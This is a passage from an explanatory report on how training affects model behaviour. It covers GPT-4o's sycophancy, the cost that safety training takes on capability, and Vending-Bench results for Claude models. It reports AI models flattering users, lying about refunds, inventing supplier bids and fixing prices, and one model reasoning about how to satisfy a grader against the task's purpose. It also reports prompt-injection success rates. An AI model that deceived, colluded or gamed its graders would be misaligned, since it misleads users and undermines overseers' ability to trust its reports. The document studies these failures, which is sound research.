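Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company gave the good metrics more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

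The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The incident is weaker evidence about causes than the Oxford experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a measure of how sycophantic the update was or results from a training run without the new reward signal. The training methods also differed. OpenAI rewarded replies that users liked, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate warm replies.

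### What earlier work on human ratings had shown

OpenAI had good reason to expect that users' ratings would push the model towards agreement. Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human judgements could teach models to give appealing but wrong answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether human ratings cause models to agree with users.

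*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analyses 15,000 pairs of replies for which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model fitted to these labels predicted the preferred reply in 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. But reinforcement learning applies the same small preference repeatedly, so its effect can build up.

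Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user mildly suggested a wrong answer, while GPT-4 was the least affected.

This evidence supports predicting the direction of the effect for ratings as a whole, but not for every form of sycophancy. As Sharma and colleagues selected replies more strongly by the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms increased and others decreased. The size of the effect would also have been hard to predict, because it differed between the five assistants.

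Sycophancy probably also has sources other than human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only been through pretraining rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so to some extent. Some of these had been fine-tuned on example replies but not yet trained on preferences, so imitation alone appears to be enough to cause sycophancy. The example replies may, however, have come from people or models that already favoured agreement.

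The Oxford result was only partly foreseeable. Someone guessing that fine-tuning usually reduces accuracy somewhat would have got the direction right, as Shi and colleagues' comparison shows. Ibrahim and colleagues made a more specific hypothesis about cases where the correct answer contradicts the user, and the accuracy gap was larger in those cases, at about 11 points compared with about 7. They did not estimate the size of the effect in advance, and Shi and colleagues' results leave its cause in dispute, at least for small models.

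OpenAI only needed to predict that the update would increase sycophancy, not by how much, to choose the right test. Sharma and colleagues had released their code and test questions in 2023, so OpenAI could have used them to check the update before launch.

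## Safety training and capability, each at the other's expense

OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before releasing its sycophantic update, but developers have long tested for the loss of ability that safety training can cause. This loss, called the alignment tax, is a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the score falls from 70 to 65, the alignment tax is 5 points.

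The measured tax, meaning the capability lost to safety training, depends on which model is used as the baseline. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer), uses the finished reasoning model as the baseline rather than the ordinary model it was built from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the effort of implementing a safety method as part of the tax, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training.

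According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax, the loss of capability from alignment training, in 2021. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on example replies and then used reinforcement learning with a reward model based on human rankings. People preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French–English translation.

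Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in updates that made the original pretraining text more likely. Raters liked the new model's replies just as much. The new model beat GPT-3 on one affected benchmark but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the penalty for differing from the starting model was simpler, but it never fully restored the reading scores and greatly lowered the replies' reward-model scores.

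### The tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss in reasoning models. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B to reason at length. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies, going through the data five times. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In the other, SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before declining.

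They tested reasoning on two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test that requires PhD-level knowledge. For safety, an automatic grader counted the harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. The grader used a broad definition of harm, and in one example it flagged the model for translating an English swear word into Spanish.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
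|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at these tests than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7 points. The small AIME24 test makes up a third of the average, but without it the losses are still about 33 and 6 points.

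Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models built on Qwen-32B. Accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and safety data, so predicting a fall would have been right every time. The size of the fall was much harder to predict, because it ranged from 1 to 23 points. A larger loss of accuracy doesn't always come with better safety. The smallest loss came from using SafeChain on a DeepSeek model, where harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On the third model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

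It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from safety training, because Huang and colleagues did not train a control model on harmless requests with equally short reasoning. Training on the same one-sentence reasoning a thousand times may teach a model to reason less, whatever the subject. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a 2025 experiment in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, so brevity is probably not the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also trained only on imitating example replies, and they caution that reinforcement learning might give different results.

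### Where the tax is smaller

Huang and colleagues suspected that training on SafeChain reduced the DeepSeek model's capability so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain replies. If a reply resembles what the model would write anyway, learning it should require smaller changes to the parameters.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, provide some evidence that training on natural replies may disturb a model's other abilities less than training on a fixed refusal. They computed the gradients for different replies to the same four harmful prompts, using Llama-3-8B. The gradient had a length of 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7.3 for natural replies that addressed each request. A shorter gradient means a smaller step, which should disturb other abilities less if everything else is equal. However,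 the measurement covered only the model's output layer, and the natural replies also differed from the refusals in length.

A reasoning model can also write its own safety examples, as in *ThinkSafe* (2026). On the small Qwen3-0.6B, this method produced a safer model than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with comparable reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* instead adds synthetic text to the pretraining data, which appears to affect general capabilities only marginally.

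How much capability a model loses also depends on which ability the developer tests. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on safety data, its score stayed at 34.2% on GPQA and fell by 1.5 points on MMLU, but it fell by 7 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly on GPQA, though its score had little room to fall, because the original 23% was no better than guessing among four options.

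Some of the smallest reported losses and gains may be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Removing the conflict from each update

InstructGPT's remedy adds general training to counteract the damage. Sun and colleagues' method, gradient projection, instead removes the part of each safety update that would affect the protected abilities. The full procedure is:

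1. Choose a few abilities to protect, and collect 100 to 200 examples of each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set of examples.
3. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, dropping any that nearly duplicate another.
4. Before each safety update, subtract the parts of the safety gradient that lie along these directions, and take the step with what remains.
5. Recompute the protected directions every few steps.

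Suppose a model has three parameters. The gradient of the helpfulness loss is (0, 2, 0) and that of the truthfulness loss is (0, 1, 1). Step 3 turns these into the perpendicular directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the safety gradient is (3, 1, −2), subtracting its parts along both directions leaves (3, 0, 0). To first order, with a step size of 0.1, the two updates have these effects:

| Loss | Ordinary safety update | Projected update |
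|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Helpfulness | −0.2 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | +0.1 | 0 |

The projected update avoids the harm to truthfulness but also gives up an improvement in helpfulness. Protecting only truthfulness would give the update (3, 1.5, −1.5), which lowers the safety loss by 1.35 and the helpfulness loss by 0.3. Sun and colleagues prove that their update lowers the safety loss fastest of all directions that leave the protected losses unchanged to first order. This condition excludes directions that would improve the protected losses as well as those that would worsen them.

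In their fullest test, they fine-tuned two models on safe replies, then trained them to prefer the safer of two replies. StrongREJECT, in the table below, is a safety test where higher scores are better.

| Model and test | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
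| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |

Projection removed about 60% of Llama's drop in IFEval score and nearly all of Qwen's. On MMLU, however, it roughly doubled Qwen's small drop, from 1.4 to 2.9 points.

These scores are more informative than the paper's headline figure, an "average gain" that rises from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. That figure averages the relative changes on ten tests of safety and ability. On one of them, SimpleQA, Llama scored 1.9% before safety training, 0.3% after it and 3.3% with projection. Because the original score is so low, the three-point difference between the last two adds about 16 points to the average, more than the entire 13-point improvement. Sun and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the average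 alone.

Mixing in general data, as Ouyang and colleagues did, worked less well here. With 10,000 general examples added, Qwen's StrongREJECT score was 73.2 instead of 95.5. Projection also added less training time. Fine-tuning on safe replies took 1 hour 49 minutes without either remedy, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general data.

Projection's weakness is that it protects only what the developer chooses. In the experiment where safety training halved Qwen's score on short factual questions to 1.6%, protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2%, but protecting only helpfulness raised it to 1.9%. A developer therefore needs to predict which abilities are at risk before the method can help.

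### How harmless training weakens safety

Training for a skill can also undo safety training. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% during reasoning training, before the researchers added any safety data. The two other reasoning models also gave more harmful answers than Qwen-32B, at 50.7% and 29.5%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this fragility to how models refuse. They gave two models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless requests but over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In a separate experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, as easily as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence.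 Zhang and colleagues conclude that such refusals are a narrow habit with little connection to the meaning of the request, and that later training can easily overwrite them.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on either hard refusals or natural replies that explain why a request is harmful, then fine-tuned them on harmless data.

| Model and safety replies | Harmful answers after safety training | After harmless fine-tuning | Increase (points) |
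|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural replies | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B, hard refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B, natural replies | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |

The models trained on natural replies ended up safer, but mainly because they started out safer. Fine-tuning on harmless data increased harmful answers about as much in these models as in those trained on hard refusals. In a third set-up, natural replies reduced the increase from 38 points to 26. Formulaic refusals may therefore explain some of the loss of safety, but clearly not all of it.

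The loss of safety is harder to predict because most of it can come late in training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its parameters moved in the direction of a copy trained on harmful replies. Early on, this distance grew quickly, from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. Extrapolating from the early scores would have badly underestimated the final loss.

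### Where the gradient formula fails

The first-order formula has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the effect of a step grows in proportion to its length. Let loss A measure performance on the new skill and loss B measure safety. Suppose their gradients are g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 3). With a step size of 0.1, a step on loss A changes the parameters by Δθ = (−0.3, −0.1). The formula predicts that loss B will change by

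g_B · Δθ = (−1)(−0.3) + 3(−0.1) = 0

so the step looks harmless. But the formula leaves out curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. A matrix H describes the curvature, and including it gives a better approximation:

change in B ≈ g_B · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Suppose H = diag(4, 0), so loss B curves sharply along the first parameter and not at all along the second. The extra term is then ½ × 4 × (−0.3)² = 0.18, and loss B rises by that amount even though the gradient formula predicts no change.

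Taking smaller steps doesn't remove the problem if the developer computes g_B only once. A step a tenth as long raises loss B by only 0.0018, but ten such steps in the same direction cover the same distance and raise it by the same 0.18. If the developer recomputes g_B after the first small step, it is (−1.12, 3), and its dot product with the next step is 0.0036 rather than zero, so the developer can detect the conflict. This is why Sun and colleagues keep updating their protected directions.

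### The argument for inevitable collapse

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that curvature makes harmless fine-tuning damage safety even when it initially seems unrelated. Their argument rests on three conditions:

- Safety is very sensitive to changes along a few directions in parameter space and hardly affected by changes along the rest.
- At first, fine-tuning barely moves the parameters along the sensitive directions.
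- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path of training towards them.

The previous example doesn't meet the second condition, because the first step moves the parameter that loss B is sensitive to. The curvature in the example is also that of loss B, whereas in Springer and colleagues' argument the curvature of loss A steers training.

A small change to the example shows how this works. Suppose loss B starts at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, and has the same curvature as before. The gradient of loss A is now (0, 1), so training initially moves only the second parameter, which doesn't affect loss B. But suppose that moving the second parameter also changes A's gradient along the first, so that A's curvature matrix has ones off the diagonal and zeros on it. Let t be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For small t, the first parameter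 moves by about t²/2, and loss B rises by

½ × 4 × (t²/2)² = t⁴/2

Springer and colleagues prove that, if certain conditions hold, the loss of safety early in training grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of the training time. With fourth-power growth, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. The loss could therefore go unnoticed at first and then seem to appear suddenly.

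The evidence for the conditions is uneven. Springer and colleagues found that safe replies are sensitive mainly to parameter changes in a few directions, which supports the first condition. They also assume that the model behaves perfectly safely before fine-tuning, but real models can fall far short of this. Qwen-32B, for example, gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time. Springer and colleagues say that their main results also hold under weaker assumptions.

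The second condition is doubtful in at least some cases. Wang and colleagues found that movement in a harmful direction was rapid early in training and then slowed, whereas Springer and colleagues' mechanism predicts slow movement that speeds up. The two groups defined their directions differently, so this isn't a direct test.

Nobody has confirmed the third condition, because Springer and colleagues considered the necessary curvature too computationally demanding to calculate. This affects both the proof and forecasting. If γ is the strength of the steering and ε is the limit on the initial overlap with the sensitive directions, the proof guarantees movement of at least γt²/2 − εt after training time t, less a term of order t³. Even ignoring that last term, the guarantee is above zero only when t is greater than 2ε/γ, and the proof covers only a short period at the start of training. If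 the initial overlap is too large or the steering too weak, the proof may not guarantee any damage. The loss of safety is "structurally inevitable", as Springer and colleagues call it, only if all three conditions hold.

In their experiments, they instead used an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the parameters along the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, ranging from harmless to openly harmful. When they trained all the parameters, the score separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, with one exception. Two of the more damaging datasets contained bad medical or financial advice, so this result is partly about emergent misalignment rather than harmless fine-tuning.

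The score showed no clear relationship with harm in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the parameters. Calculating the score also requires the parameters from after fine-tuning, so a developer could use it to flag a suspicious model before testing its replies, but not to predict the loss of safety before training.

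## The business training that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models, and the researchers published what they trained on. Much less is public about a 2026 case involving a large commercial model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concluded that one part of Claude Opus 4.7's training had made the model behave worse. The company left that part out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier for others to cheat.

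Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, its report on testing the model, explains this briefly. Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which are other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed" to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

The explanation gives no method, date or effect size. Anthropic says it monitors and investigates how different training environments (simulated tasks in which a model acts and earns rewards) affect a model's behaviour. For Opus 4.8, this included having an older Claude model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate how concerning each one was. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the fault in Opus 4.7 this way, but it must have found the fault before it finished training Opus 4.8,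 released on 28 May 2026. It also doesn't say what the business environments rewarded, so outsiders can't tell whether lying earned the model a higher score.

### A simulated year of running a vending machine

The clearest public evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, keeps the machine stocked, sets prices and handles complaints. The instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and the headline score is the average final balance over five runs. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can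 email, trade with and pay each other.

The balance doesn't show how a model made its money, so Andon Labs also looks for misconduct in the transcripts. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. In Opus 4.8, Andon Labs found only the price-fixing, and less of it. Price-fixing is usually illegal, but sellers can do it without deceiving each other, so Opus 4.8 improved more on honesty than on obeying the law.

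It also made much less money. The table shows the final balances that Anthropic reported at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run it paid a supplier over $9,000 for a "membership". It also negotiated poorly, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 got from suppliers. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's lower earnings to these two weaknesses.

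Some of the other failures have no obvious connection to the missing training. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it priced a Coke well above its competitors and kept that price after sales had stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

### Resistance to prompt injection

Scam emails resemble prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while working, such as a web page or a file. If training against adversarial agents had made Opus 4.7 more suspicious of such material, removing that training could also have made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic tested both models with attackers that adapt to a model's defences. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

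| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Operating a computer | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Browsing the web | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.8 was worse in two settings and better in the third. The browsing test somewhat favoured Opus 4.8, because professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other models. The computer-use test had only 14 cases, but with 200 attempts at each, the attacker succeeded in seven cases against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 4.7.

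Anthropic says in its summary that its safeguards close the gap between the models in practice. This is true for browsing. In coding, however, attacks were still about five times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, and in computer use eight times as likely. Anthropic acknowledges a slight decline in coding and argues that Opus 4.8 better balances robustness and false alarms. When explaining the training it removed, Anthropic mentions scams and negotiation but not prompt injection, so a connection between the removal and the higher attack success is plausible but unproven.

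### The gains in honesty

Most of the evidence that Opus 4.8 is more honest comes from tests unrelated to business. In one, Anthropic gave the model a transcript of a coding session that had partly failed and asked it to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time. In its launch post, Anthropic describes the model as about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. (The system card also claims a five-fold improvement over Mythos Preview, but the rate it gives for that model, 27.6%, would make it more than seven-fold.)

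In another test, the model had to report statistics from data containing a few bad measurements, which the existing code handled unreasonably. Earlier models often noticed the problem and reported the misleading number anyway, but Opus 4.8 never did this. On a test of overconfidence, Opus 4.8 behaved badly a tenth as often as Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that these tests are fairly simple and much shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely.

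Opus 4.8 also gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.7 on four tests of factual knowledge, mainly because it declined to answer more often. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from correct ones, the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. When the instructions gave the model a human identity and a user asked whether it was human, Opus 4.8 admitted to being an AI 97% of the time, about as often as Opus 4.7.

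It is less clear whether Opus 4.8 behaves as well when it doesn't suspect a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that an early version could tell real transcripts from synthetic copies of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 also reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic found no sign that this led to more bad behaviour. However, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review the assessment, and the review noted that no test was designed specifically to detect a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

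The vending transcripts are a similar reason for caution. When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest or illegal scheme, it usually cited the risk of punishment in its written reasoning. In one case it declined to collude, writing that doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons instead. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acts as it does, but if a model behaves well because it predicts a penalty for behaving badly, it may not do so when it predicts none.

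### How much the removed training explains

Anthropic is better placed than anyone else to know what caused the dishonesty, because it can inspect its own training runs. It also acted on its conclusion, even though that meant a lower score on a well-known public test. The results fit its explanation too, since one would expect a model without training in business and in handling adversaries to negotiate badly and fall for scams.

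On the other hand, the explanation suits Anthropic, because it makes a poor result look like evidence of care. Anthropic also published no data to support it, such as an ablation run. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 is no substitute for an ablation run, because Opus 4.8 scores higher on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, and removing some training would not explain those gains.

Opus 4.8 ended with $7,945 less than Opus 4.7 at Max effort, but only $2,184 less at High effort. Andon Labs found that at Max effort Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, the system condenses the earlier text and some detail is lost. This happened more than twice as often to Opus 4.8 at Max effort. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 earned less because it lost more detail this way. If so, excessive reasoning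 caused most of the gap at Max effort, and the missing business training explains at most the smaller gap at High.

Opus 4.8 also did worse than its predecessor on Blueprint-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test of spatial reasoning, which business training should hardly affect. But it improved from 9.9% to 15.5% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows in sales, finance and other departments. So Opus 4.8 did not lose business ability in general. Its decline seems to be concentrated in dealing with other parties who want its money.

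The cause of the honesty gains is even less certain. Anthropic trains its models directly to be honest, and it may have changed that training between the two versions. On the MASK benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored about as well as the older Opus 4.5 and better than both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so honesty under pressure seems to have fallen by Opus 4.6, the first of the models that Andon Labs reported for deception. Anthropic names only Opus 4.7 in its explanation, as an example. Opus 4.6's behaviour supports that explanation if it had similar business training, but otherwise shows that something else can produce the same dishonesty.

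### Fable 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a return to deception. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival distributor with lower prices, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's prices. It still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting.

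Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This evidence is limited, because with so few runs a gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Even after adjusting for this, its rate of messages about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

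Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties, and according to TechFeed, Anthropic announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Its average balance on Vending-Bench 2 was $11,182, the highest on the leaderboard. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Its competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began coordinating prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

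TechRepublic and Vending Times present the $11,182 as the result of the competition between these models, but TechFeed's more detailed account says it came from the solo test. In the competition, Opus 5 came second (about $7,000), behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200). The record balance and the broken agreements therefore probably come from different runs.

| Model | Balance in the solo test | Deception reported in Vending-Bench |
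|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 to $5,787 | None found |
| Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |

### Whether higher earnings require deception

No Claude model in the table combines high earnings with honesty. This is only weak evidence that the two are incompatible, because the five models come from one developer and probably share much of their training. Fable 5 was deceptive without earning much, which put it well below the Pareto frontier.

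GPT-5.5 is better evidence against a necessary trade-off. It never accepted an offer to fix prices in the five Arena runs, but it finished ahead of Fable 5, which kept making such offers. GPT-5.6 Sol earned slightly more than Opus 5, but it undercut the minimum price it had suggested, so its result is weak evidence about how much honesty reduces earnings. The runs with Fable 5 show that the model most eager to collude doesn't always win, but not how much a completely honest model could earn.

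The skills also differ in how closely they are tied to dishonesty. A model doesn't need to lie to recognise a scam, so Opus 4.8 could have kept its $9,000 without deceiving anyone. Bargaining is more closely tied to dishonesty, because an invented quote from a rival may lower a price further than a truthful refusal to pay. Training on profit alone would reward both skills in the same way.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the reward could separate them. Suppose an honest negotiation saves $100 on an order and a false claim saves $140. If the reward counts only money, the false claim wins. Now suppose a second grader catches the lie with probability p and deducts the equivalent of $200. The false claim is then worth, on average,

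140 − 200p

which is less than 100 when p is above 0.2. The penalty makes honesty the better strategy only for lies that the grader catches more than a fifth of the time. A lie that it catches 5% of the time is still worth $130, so training would continue to encourage it, whereas one that it catches 60% of the time is worth only $20.

Fable 5's behaviour looks a little like this. It lied to suppliers and colluded, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs suggests that which behaviours the model refuses may depend on how easy they are to detect rather than how much harm they do. It calls this speculative, and Anthropic has not published the rewards that would confirm it.

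Anthropic doesn't treat the trade-off as necessary. In May 2026 it said it was working on training to improve business ability while keeping the model's behaviour ethical. If Opus 5 received such training, the business ability returned but the model didn't stay honest when competing with other agents. Otherwise, both Opus 5's record and its deception came from some other improvement.

### What was known beforehand

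*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gave good reason to expect that training for business success would encourage deception. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played the customers, voters and readers, and the training favoured the messages it preferred. El and Zou then measured how often the messages were false or harmful, and mainly reported the percentage increases over the models before this training.

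| Training goal | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Engagement | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

In all three tasks, deception or disinformation rose by a larger percentage than success did, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The 188.6% rise in disinformation doesn't show how common it became, since a rare behaviour can nearly triple and still be rare. A language model simulated the audience, and real customers might punish false claims that the simulated audience let pass. But the experiment is better evidence about cause than the comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, because it compared the same models before and after a known change in training.

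Anthropic had also seen warning signs in an earlier model, Opus 4.6. When that model set a Vending-Bench record, Andon Labs said it "took concerning actions more often than prior models", according to Inc. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Anthropic knew of the tests, since its system card for Opus 4.6 included a section on Andon Labs' work. By then, it may already have planned or begun the business training for Opus 4.7.

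One could therefore reasonably have predicted that the training would make Opus 4.7 more deceptive in business. Predicting dishonesty outside business would have been harder, because El and Zou looked for deception only in the kinds of message they had trained the models to write. In its brief explanation, Anthropic doesn't say how far the dishonesty spread in Opus 4.7. The research organisation Transluce cites the case in a later study, in which it tries to forecast side effects by reading training data.

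The drawbacks of removing the training were partly predictable too. Anyone who knew what it taught could have guessed that Opus 4.8 would be worse at bargaining and spotting scams. They would not have predicted that it would lose thirty times as much money to fraud, or foreseen the drop in earnings at Max effort, which seems to have had a different cause.

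## Narrow training data with broad effects on behaviour

Bad behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the training is easier to study in models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of reply than in a commercial model such as Opus 4.7. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported in February 2025.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

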